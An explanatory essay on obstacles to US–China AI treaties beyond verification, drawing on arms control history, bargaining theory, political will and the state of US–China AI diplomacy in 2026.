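# Why international AI treaties could fail for reasons other than verification

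## What a treaty negotiation must achieve, and where AI talks stood in December 2026

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would set binding limits on how governments, and the companies on their territory, develop or use AI systems. The usual argument for one is that developers who skimp on safety can outpace careful ones, and that no government wants to restrict its own companies while a rival leaves its companies unrestricted. The United States and China matter most because their companies build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time.

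By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to the American side, their leaders had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. None of these agreements was a treaty limiting AI.

Debate about AI treaties often centres on whether each side could verify that the other was keeping its word, which is a serious concern. But governments have also failed to conclude arms control agreements, or lost them afterwards, for reasons that better inspection would not have fixed. Those reasons arise at different stages of a treaty's life.

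### From first talks to withdrawal

Governments must first agree to talk. Most ideas for treaties fail at this step, because leaders see no problem worth negotiating about, expect to gain more from competing, or think that merely meeting the rival would hurt them politically. A frightening crisis can change their minds. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, traces serious nuclear diplomacy to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

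Delegations must next bargain over what the treaty limits and how tightly, which states must join, how inspectors will check compliance, and what happens after a breach. Talks can stall at this stage because the two sides' demands are incompatible, because one government ties the subject to another dispute, or because the technology has changed by the time a draft is ready.

Once negotiators agree on a text, states can sign it. For most arms control treaties, signing announces that a state intends to join but does not yet bind it. To be bound, the state must ratify the treaty, which takes the domestic approval its constitution requires. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, so 34 can block a treaty when all 100 are present. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but a successor can usually drop it just as easily.

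A ratified treaty may still have no force. Treaties usually enter into force, meaning that their obligations become binding, only after a set number of states, and sometimes particular states, have ratified them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is the standard example. Its terms require 44 named countries to ratify, and in 2023 Baker counted eight that had not. The treaty is still not in force, although an international network of some 300 sensor stations, built to verify it, already monitors for nuclear explosions.

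After that, each party has to comply and to believe that the others are complying. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite international inspections, which led governments to strengthen the inspection system considerably. Finally, a party can leave. Arms control treaties commonly allow withdrawal after some months' notice. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them, and went on to build them. Specialists use the term "breakout" for leaving or cheating to gain a lead before the other parties can respond.

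### When is a deal possible at all?

Two ideas from the study of negotiation help explain much of what goes wrong at the bargaining stage. A party's reservation point is the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal.

Suppose two governments are negotiating a compute cap, a limit on the number of operations anyone may use to train one AI model, measured in units of 10²⁶ operations. Country A leads in AI and wants a high cap. It would rather have no treaty than a cap below 2, because the harm to its companies would outweigh the gain in safety. Country B is behind and wants a low cap. It would rather have no treaty than a cap above 6, because A could then pull ahead almost as fast as before. These limits, 2 and 6, are the countries' reservation points, and any cap between them leaves both countries better off than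 no treaty. If *a* is the lowest cap A accepts and *b* is the highest B accepts, a deal is possible only when *a* ≤ *b*.

Now suppose A's minimum is 8 instead of 2. No number satisfies both governments, so the bargaining range is empty, and even skilled diplomats can't produce a treaty on these terms unless the parties' interests change. A serious accident might persuade A's leaders that an unlimited race is more dangerous than they had thought and lower their minimum to 5, which would open a narrow range from 5 to 6. B might also add something to the package that A values for other reasons.

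In the original case, where the range runs from 2 to 6, suppose that neither side knows the other's limit. A's delegation announces that it will never go below 7, and B's that it will never go above 1. These are negotiating red lines, demands or concessions that a party says it will not go past, and neither matches the party's real reservation point. Both delegations have a motive to exaggerate, since A would much rather end at 6 than at 2 and B the reverse. If each believes the other, or each has stated its red line too publicly to retreat, the talks break down even though a cap of 3, 4 or 5 would have suited both.

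A journalist outside the room can't tell whether talks failed because no deal was acceptable to every party or because the parties didn't find one that was, yet the two failures call for different remedies. Private contacts and a good mediator may help parties find an acceptable deal, but only if one exists. The difficulty of telling the two apart also makes it hard to learn from past failures, because governments rarely publish their reservation points, even years later.

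A range that both sides can see may not be enough either. B might be happy with a cap of 4 but still refuse to sign, because it expects A to abandon the cap as soon as a breakthrough makes that worthwhile. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### What an AI treaty might limit, and how anyone would check

In nuclear arms control, verification begins with self-reporting. States declare what they hold and where, and inspectors test the declarations by counting, weighing and measuring, with cameras and tamper-proof seals to cover the time between visits. Satellites are used to look for anything undeclared. Some early treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied only on satellites and, presumably, spies. Baker judges that the strongest widely used system of each kind has had no known major failure, though these systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious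 cheating. Weaker earlier systems missed secret facilities.

The obvious equivalent for AI is the specialised computer chip. Training a frontier model normally takes very large numbers of chips, and inspectors can count them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined an agreed threshold on training compute, like the cap in the example above. They chose it to illustrate how checking would work and did not recommend it as the best policy. They thought an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a developer's argument that a system is safe. But they considered the science of AI safety too immature for that, so they used the size of a training run as a stand-in for its risk.

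In Scher and Thiergart's method, inspectors locate the chips, rule out facilities that could not support a large training run, and check whether the rest have enough unexplained computing time to break the limit. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can perform about 6.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 200 days, enough to break a cap of 4 × 10²⁶. If inspectors can confirm that half of the chip-hours went to other work, at most 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations remain, and the centre could not have broken the cap by itself. But developers can spread one training run over several sites, so Scher and Thiergart would monitor even fairly small facilities. They judged most of the technical tools to be years from ready, but thought that physical access to data centres could often substitute for them.

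A cap on compute is only one possible rule. Baker gives other examples: an independent auditor would have to approve certain high-risk training runs in advance, or a developer would have to stop training a model once its ability to mount cyberattacks reached a set level. A treaty could also set a behavioural red line, which forbids a particular use or capability of AI regardless of the model's size.

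Baker is fairly optimistic about the central worry, arguing that two steps would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level nuclear negotiators have managed before. The first is enough preparation, above all on methods for inspecting chips without exposing trade and state secrets. The second is a modest verification system that governments start early and expand later. This conclusion covers only large-scale training on specialised chips. Baker also expected governments to accept less cost and intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, because in 2023 they ranked AI lower among threats to their security.

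### The other reasons for failure

Both works set aside most other things that could go wrong. Scher and Thiergart assume "substantial political will", meaning committed support from key decision-makers. In a single footnote, Baker lists eight reasons besides verification why negotiations could fail and declares them beyond the scope of the study. The names in the left-hand column are Baker's, lightly reworded, but the definitions and stages do not come from the footnote.

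| Obstacle | What it means | Where it mostly acts |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of political will at the top | Too few people with the power to act see the same problem, favour a common remedy and will pay its costs | Agreeing to talk |
| International tensions | Hostility makes any cooperation with the rival look dangerous or disloyal | Agreeing to talk, bargaining |
| Misunderstood red lines | Negotiators misjudge what the other side would really accept | Bargaining |
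| Issue linkage | A government makes agreement on one matter depend on agreement or behaviour on another | Bargaining |
| Rapid technological advance | The technology outgrows the terms that negotiators are drafting or have agreed | Bargaining, compliance |
| Commitment problems | Both sides like the deal today, but one will have reason to break it later and both know this | Bargaining, withdrawal |
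| Partisan obstruction | Domestic opponents block approval, sometimes to deny the government a success | Ratification |
| Anti-regulation advocacy | Companies and other groups campaign against limits | Any stage |

The footnote is weak evidence because Baker gives no cases for these eight factors, does not rank them and does not estimate how often each has ended a negotiation. The factors also overlap. Lobbying can erode political will long before a treaty reaches a legislature, and hostility between governments makes every promise harder to believe. Still, the list is a useful corrective to a debate about inspectors and chips, because several of the factors can end a negotiation before anyone has discussed inspection.

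### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The year's diplomacy ran through three meetings between President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping.

Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers trade boards, rare earths, Boeing aircraft and beef, but does not mention AI.

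AI came up again in September, when Xi paid a state visit to Washington. Days before the summit, the two countries' trade teams also held talks on AI (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used those meetings to press for a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). At the summit, the governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish such a channel.

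The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promises the next exchange by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two results but uses the term "AI". The American label can mislead because AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, whereas the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI, as its word for AI in general.

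At the summit, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported "no major breakthroughs". The leaders also seemed to want different things from the AI talks. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

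The incident channel was a modest step, but Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on what the November dialogue should discuss, describes much the same gaps. The two countries still had to decide what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control over a model, how quickly a government must report an incident, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. People involved on the Chinese side had told the commentator that time had been very short in September, and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November.

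By 11 November, Bessent had told the National Committee on US-China Relations in a speech that, on Trump's instructions, work had begun on a new round of AI dialogue and that the two governments were setting up the direct channel, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. The most definite result on AI comes from Bessent, who told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions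 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

If that understanding became a treaty clause, it would be a behavioural red line, and its scope would matter a great deal. Bessent described it both as covering any military decision that an AI system makes and as covering only major military operations. A system that selects targets for a single drone might fall under the wider version but not the narrower one. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

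There is weaker evidence for the broader claim that the US and Chinese leaders agreed on AI guardrails in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) attributes the phrase to Trump, who told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into a definition. This news aggregator's account of one president's interview is evidence that Trump spoke favourably of guardrails in general, but it does not establish that the two governments adopted any.

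It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue promised for November. The Korea Times took the September wording to refer to the Shenzhen summit itself. Yet five days after that summit, a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should take up next, still gave the next session as due in November. The article proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a step towards actual rules, but in late November it was still a proposal from someone outside the talks.

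By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had barely begun to bargain. The announced results contained no limits on training compute, chips or model capabilities, so there was nothing yet for inspectors to verify or for the Senate to vote on. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters listed tariff cuts and the trade truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

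## How far failed talks were really about verification

People who see verification as the main obstacle to arms control usually worry that rivals will cheat. Political scientists have developed a subtler version of the argument. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle: whatever two rivals would settle through an arms race, they could in principle settle by treaty and save the cost of the weapons, yet they rarely do. Fear of secret cheating doesn't explain this by itself, because a government that wants to prove its good faith can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman's answer is that letting inspectors in can be dangerous. The argument has five steps:

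1. A state will keep to a limit on its weapons only if its rival would probably catch it cheating.
2. Satellites and spies can't give that assurance for every weapon, so some limits need inspectors on the ground.
3. Inspectors also learn things that have nothing to do with the limit, such as how well a base is defended.
4. If the rival learns too much, it may gain more by using the knowledge, in an attack or an arms build-up, than by keeping the deal.
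5. When assurance requires more access than is safe, the two states can't agree on a treaty, even though one would leave both better off.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

### The model and its evidence

They turn the argument into a game between a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose a secret programme costs 4 units and has a one-in-five chance of quickly producing a weapon, which would be worth 50 units more to the cheat than being caught and punished. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 50 − 4 = 6. Suppose also that a treaty saves the two sides 10 units, and that the rival can offer all 10 as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses the reward if the programme succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if it fails and monitoring detects it. If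 *p* is the chance of detection, honesty pays when

(0.2 + 0.8*p*) × 10 ≥ 6,

which means that *p* must be at least 0.5.

Suppose a treaty needs a *p* of at least 0.5 and satellites alone give 0.3, so it also needs inspectors. If any access that raises *p* above 0.4 would show the rival enough to make an attack attractive, no level of access is both sufficient and safe. If engineers find a less revealing way to inspect, and the safe maximum rises to 0.7, any level from 0.5 to 0.7 will work.

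Coe and Vaynman prove that the two states in their model would always make a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however great the temptation to cheat. But this result depends on what the model leaves out. Each state is a single decision-maker, both know every number in the game, and they can compensate each other with concessions on other disputes. Nobody can misjudge a red line or lose a vote in the Senate, so we can't conclude from the model that those things matter less than inspection.

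The historical cases are more persuasive. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed limits on large warships, which took years to build in plain view. They failed to agree limits on armies and aircraft, which a government could expand quickly from conscripts and civilian factories. Checking limits on those would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. This fits the theory well. Yet Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that Germany and Japan later abandoned the naval treaties after political changes at home, so easy monitoring helped make those treaties possible but did not preserve them.

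A Cold War case comes closer to an experiment. In talks on intermediate-range missiles from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections either. When talks resumed in 1985, the Americans devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. The sensor doesn't fully explain the agreement, though, because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power by then. By Coe and Vaynman's own account, Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military was resisting inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

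In Iraq, the trade-off combined with a misunderstanding. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and at the agency that concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to fear inspections. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

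The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases matter. But that share is not an estimate of how often the trade-off blocked a treaty, and Coe and Vaynman chose the settings for variety rather than at random.

### How much certainty is enough?

Other scholars blame domestic politics for failed talks. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is an obstacle only because each side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. The long dispute over banning all nuclear tests is hard to explain this way.

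In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) found that states agreed on verification when the key players at home and abroad wanted the accord and thought that workable checks would not cost too much. They failed to agree because the superpowers treated verification as a contest, which encouraged cheating and spying, and because players who did not want limits deliberately made the practical problems worse. Whether verification is "adequate" is therefore a political judgment. Seismologists can estimate the smallest explosion they would probably detect, but governments have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

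Verification posed real technical problems. In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva outlined a monitoring system for a complete test ban, but Corden recounts that later work showed underground tests were harder to detect than the experts had expected. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and their 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. A tester might also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, points out that this was physically possible but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out.

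American demands also changed. In 1974 the two countries signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, and they relied on seismology to check it. More than a decade later, with the treaty still unratified, *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, reported that distant seismic stations could not measure explosions accurately enough. The governments spent 1982 to 1990 renegotiating how to verify this treaty and a companion one, although both countries had abided by them since 1977.

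In the 1980s Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, defined effective verification as detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, Secretary of State James Baker later said the United States must also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. A paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, called a verifiable ban on all tests "a contradiction in terms" because no technology could give absolute assurance about very small explosions. No complete ban could meet this much stricter standard, since a violator can always choose a smaller explosion.

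Meanwhile, detection kept improving. Gregory van der Vink reported that new methods using seismic waves recorded closer to the source entered routine use from about 2004, and that fewer than one event a year still puzzled analysts. The Senate had rejected the complete test ban in 1999, and the ban has still not entered into force despite better detection.

Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, concluded that the main obstacle to further limits on nuclear testing was that several American administrations were unwilling to consider giving up new warhead designs. Paine had been a Senate aide on nuclear testing, so this is partly a participant's view. Better evidence comes from the Reagan administration itself, which, Gallagher records, announced that a complete ban was not an American priority even if the United States could satisfactorily verify it.

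### What the treaty record can show

If verification were usually decisive, one might expect few treaties without it. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has a database of arms control agreements that allows a rough check. In April 2026 the Centre brought together about 60 specialists and students for a two-day research sprint, which produced several short analyses.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight:

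| Level | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body has access and checks what states report |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves and nobody checks |
| Consultation | States can raise concerns, with no binding procedure |
| None | No oversight at all |

Governments often sign arms control agreements without any formal means of checking them. Nearly 40% of the agreements studied had none, making this the largest of the four groups.

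Verification is important nonetheless. An agreement without an oversight clause may still be easy to monitor, as the naval treaties were. Others require so little that cheating would be pointless. Mauricio Baker describes a 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia that had no verification of its own. American intelligence agencies said they could not confidently check Russian compliance once an older treaty's inspections ended, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because a large arsenal was expensive to maintain.

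*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) uses the same database to examine why states sign treaties and then fail to ratify them. It finds no statistically significant link between missing ratifications and the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty. If anything, treaties with more mechanisms had slightly fewer missing ratifications. Counting mechanisms is a crude measure, since one intrusive inspection may trouble a government more than five routine reports. Before anyone signed, negotiators will also have removed many of the inspections that governments could not accept.

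A more basic limitation is that governments concluded all these agreements. If fear of inspectors killed a negotiation, the database has no treaty to record, so concluded treaties are a poor guide to how often that fear prevents agreement. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, offers a better starting point, a dataset of agreements proposed since 1945, whether or not states signed them. Even that would miss ideas that no government dared to propose.

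Baker's favourable record of nuclear monitoring also covers only governments that accepted monitoring, so it can't explain why others refused. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the standard international inspections. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities that those inspections missed. Since the late 1990s many states have accepted wider inspections, and only Iran is known to have seriously tested them. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three suspect sites there but could not establish exactly what had happened.

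Strong monitoring does not guarantee that a treaty will last, either. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, using weights they chose themselves. The INF Treaty scored 53.7, among the highest, but it collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and their joint commission failed to resolve the dispute (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

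### Would the objector sign with a perfect monitor?

When a government or a senator calls a treaty unverifiable, it helps to ask whether they would sign if monitoring detected every violation immediately, cost nothing, and revealed only whether the parties were complying. The answer helps to show whether verification is the real obstacle. Better sensors or more discreet inspections might secure the treaty if the objector would sign under those conditions, but not otherwise.

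The Reagan administration in effect said that even perfect verification would not change its position. Few objectors are so candid, but negotiators can ask them to specify in advance how large a violation the system must catch, how reliably and how soon. Someone who raises the requirement every time engineers meet it would probably still object if monitoring were perfect. This is only a clue, because a newly discovered way to cheat can justify a stricter requirement.

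An objector can also have a good reason to refuse a treaty, since even perfect verification would leave the challenge of "deterring and defeating" a state that chose to break the rules (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). Coe and Vaynman would answer that this state could have armed just as fast without a treaty, so the other side loses nothing by signing. That holds only if the other side can respond as fast under the treaty as it could have without one; otherwise, the difficulty is a commitment problem.

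Daley's essay describes an AI agreement that we can try the test on. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and undeclared runs of that size would be illegal. Developers could still train ever larger models, but neither government would be taken by surprise. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. A perfect monitor would reveal no secrets other than the declared runs, which the agreement is meant to disclose.

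The numbers below are invented. A government signs if the warning it gains is worth more than the secrecy it loses.

| Situation | Value of warning about the rival | Value of hiding its own runs | Harm from other leaked secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects no lasting lead; ordinary inspections | 5 | 3 | 4 | −2, refuses |
| Expects no lasting lead; perfect monitor | 5 | 3 | 0 | +2, signs |
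| Expects its lead to become decisive; perfect monitor | 5 | 12 | 0 | −7, refuses |

A government that expects no lasting lead has a genuine verification problem. Daley warns that inspectors checking a data centre could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. AI makes this worse by extracting more secrets from the same records. A government that fears such leaks will release less data. Domestic opponents can then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of leaks. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected state can confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, but concedes that it is conjecture whether this would work against a determined foreign government.

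Better monitoring doesn't help when a government expects its lead to become decisive, because advance warning would give its rival time to react, and the leader wants to prevent that. Daley assumes for the sake of the analysis that both countries want the warning, and states the limit of that assumption: "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

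## Political will at the top of governments

Commentators usually blame a lack of political will when governments show too little interest in restraint to negotiate it. This explanation is circular if the only evidence for it is that no treaty appeared. A useful definition of political will has to identify signs that an observer could look for before the talks fail.

*Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) gives a four-part definition. Political will exists when (1) enough decision-makers (2) share an understanding of a particular problem on the government's formal agenda and (3) are committed to (4) a remedy that they all recognise and that could work. The table adapts these four parts to treaties.

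| Part | Evidence that it is present | What can be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough decision-makers | Everyone who could block the measure supports it or lets it pass | Support from advisers or experts who have no power to decide |
| A shared view of the problem | Leaders describe the danger in similar terms and want to act soon | Leaders use one word for different dangers |
| Commitment | Leaders assign staff and money, and make promises that would be embarrassing to drop | Statements that cost nothing to abandon |
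| A common remedy that could work | Leaders back the same kind of limit and will fund and enforce it | Endless study, or a rule that leaders expect to fail |

Post and colleagues wrote about policy within one country, but a treaty needs at least two governments to have the political will for the same remedy at the same time. Suppose one government fears that terrorists will use AI models to design weapons and wants to stop companies from publishing those models. Another fears losing control of its own AI systems and wants a cap on compute. Both governments may have strong political will to act at home but none for a joint treaty.

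The number of decision-makers needed can also change during the process. A US president can open talks almost alone but needs the Senate to ratify a treaty. Post and colleagues give the example of American health care reform, in which the Democrats lost one Senate seat in a special election and with it the 60 votes they needed to end debate. In an extreme autocracy, the ruler's intention is nearly all that matters, but Post and colleagues argue that even most undemocratic governments can't change policy much unless several powerful people agree or stand aside.

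Some specialists would drop the term "political will" altogether. *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a guide on the British government's website, advises treating inaction as a collective action problem, in which people who would all gain from a measure each have reasons not to act. For example, two presidents might both want limits on AI while each waits for the other to propose them. Since both already favor limits, they need a way to act together rather than more persuasion. The four-part definition partly meets this objection because it requires the analyst to say which part of political will is missing, not just that will is absent.

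### Public opinion and administrative capacity

A popular treaty may still lack political will. Raile, Raile and colleagues (2014) argue in *Defining Public Will* that a country contains several publics at once, and that even public will is not the same as majority opinion because it also takes resolve to keep acting together. In a hypothetical poll of 100 voters, 70 favour an AI treaty and 30 oppose it. If only 4 of the supporters but 8 of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a leader who signs the treaty gains 4 votes and loses 8.

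Poll results also depend on the wording of the question. Someone who says that the government should regulate AI may be thinking of chatbots for children, and may dislike a treaty that limits their own country's companies and admits foreign inspectors. To compare American and Chinese opinion, pollsters would have to ask similar samples in both countries the same question about a reciprocal limit. Even matching answers would not carry the same political weight in Washington and Beijing. Post and colleagues observe that regular, free elections tend to pull leaders towards public opinion, though imperfectly, whereas in authoritarian states the two sometimes agree because leaders have shaped public opinion.

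Capacity is hard to separate from political will. Post and colleagues count it as part of political will, because a government can announce a policy and then underfund it. Still, separating the two helps explain why a treaty failed. A president who lacks experienced negotiators can hire some, but that won't help if the president doesn't want a deal. The distinction is hardest to draw when a leader knowingly leaves the posts empty, since the shortage is then evidence of weak commitment.

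### Why rivals open talks

In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) explains reluctance to negotiate with a trade-off that goes back to Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy. Cooperation would save both rivals money on new weapons and, more importantly, lower the risk of a crisis or war. But each side wants the best possible terms and may have to make concessions, either on weapons or in a political dispute.

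Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader thinks a treaty would save 3 units of military spending. It would also make a disaster that does 200 units of damage one percentage point less likely, which is worth another 2. The leader expects to make concessions worth 8, so a total gain of 5 doesn't justify talks. Then a frightening incident persuades the leader that the treaty would cut the chance of disaster by five percentage points. The gain rises to 3 + 10 = 13, and talks look worthwhile. But if the rival notices the leader's new eagerness and demands concessions worth 14, talks no longer look worthwhile.

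Weisiger thinks this fear of seeming eager is a real obstacle. Advocates of arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow all have to worry that the other side will demand more concessions if they show enthusiasm. Weisiger sees a similar logic in China's apparent use of its crisis hotline with Washington: the more Americans stress the hotline's importance, the better China can show resolve by refusing to answer. The planned AI incident channel could go unanswered for the same reason, particularly since Washington had pressed for it.

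Pressure from other states, international organisations and campaigners can help, because then neither rival has to be the one that asks, though Weisiger doubts it can do much. Advocates inside a country can also change how leaders understand a problem or use the news media to get it onto the agenda. Sometimes a change of procedure is enough. Post and colleagues recall that members of the US Congress agreed for years that the country had too many military bases, but each fought to save the local one. In the late 1980s Congress set up a commission to draw up a single list, which the president and Congress had to accept or reject as a whole, so members no longer had to vote on each base.

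### Did the Cuban Missile Crisis produce the test ban?

Many people believe that governments will limit AI only after a serious scare, and they usually cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 as the precedent. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Weisiger writes that it took the crisis to "drive home the threat of nuclear conflict", and that nothing comparable has since frightened the leaders of today's great powers.

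The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may well have changed what leaders would accept in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but the idea and much of the drafting came before it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had opened formal talks on a test ban in Geneva in 1958, and they stopped testing for almost three years. In August 1962, the United States and Britain proposed a draft that would have allowed underground tests, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow took about ten days to settle a treaty with much the same scope.

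Other crises did not lead to arms control as the Cuban missile crisis did. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, which set arms control back. In November 1983, some Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for preparations for an attack. Talks on intermediate-range missiles broke off the same month. Weisiger finds it far from obvious that this episode, or the Cold War's false alarms, made governments much more open to arms control. The Cuban crisis may have had more effect because it was public and both leaders had to manage it personally, whereas few people knew about Able Archer at the time.

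Leaders can also draw the wrong lesson from a crisis. Weisiger suggests that a nuclear scare over Ukraine might convince Russian policymakers that brinkmanship works. Something similar could happen with AI. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported. If US leaders see the next serious incident as Chinese aggression, it will strengthen the case for racing. It would help a treaty only if both governments saw a shared danger that a limit could reduce.

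Leaders do not always need a crisis to reach an agreement. The United States and Russia concluded the New START treaty in 2010 without a recent crisis comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

### How New START ended without a successor

New START limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia and capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. In 2021, days before the treaty would have lapsed, President Joe Biden and President Vladimir Putin extended it to 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed no further extension, so both governments knew five years ahead when it would end. It expired with no treaty to replace it.

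*Nuclear Arms Control in the First Year of the Second Trump Administration* (Ifft, 2026) recounts how Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 stopped work on a successor to New START. Inspections under New START had already stopped because of COVID-19, and Russia refused to resume them. It later withheld data that the treaty required. In June 2023 the Biden administration offered talks without preconditions, and Moscow seemed receptive at first but then declined. In July 2025 Trump said of New START, "That's not an agreement you want expiring." His meeting with Putin in Alaska the next month produced nothing of substance on the treaty. Putin then offered to observe its main limits for one more year if the United States did the same, which Trump called "a good idea".

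In an introduction to the essay, the former ambassador James Goodby considers three explanations. One or both governments may have decided that a new agreement was not in their interest. The United States may have been unable to do the work because the new administration had high staff turnover, disrupted agencies and slow confirmations of senior officials. Or American officials may not have known what to aim for, now that China was rapidly building up its nuclear forces as well.

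Goodby credits the staffing explanation to Ifft, who mentions only briefly that former negotiators said government job cuts had reduced expertise at the State Department and elsewhere. This could help explain why no full successor was ready, since such a treaty needs years of specialist work. But the Biden administration, which Goodby points out had a smoothly running national security staff, also gave no clear signal of what it wanted.

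Staffing is an even weaker explanation for the lack of a stopgap agreement. Ifft calls an agreement to keep observing the treaty's three central limits the simplest solution, and Putin had already proposed one. Accepting his proposal would have required few negotiators, but it would have interfered with American plans. The United States appeared to be starting to put warheads back on missiles and to make bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons again, which could take it over all three limits.

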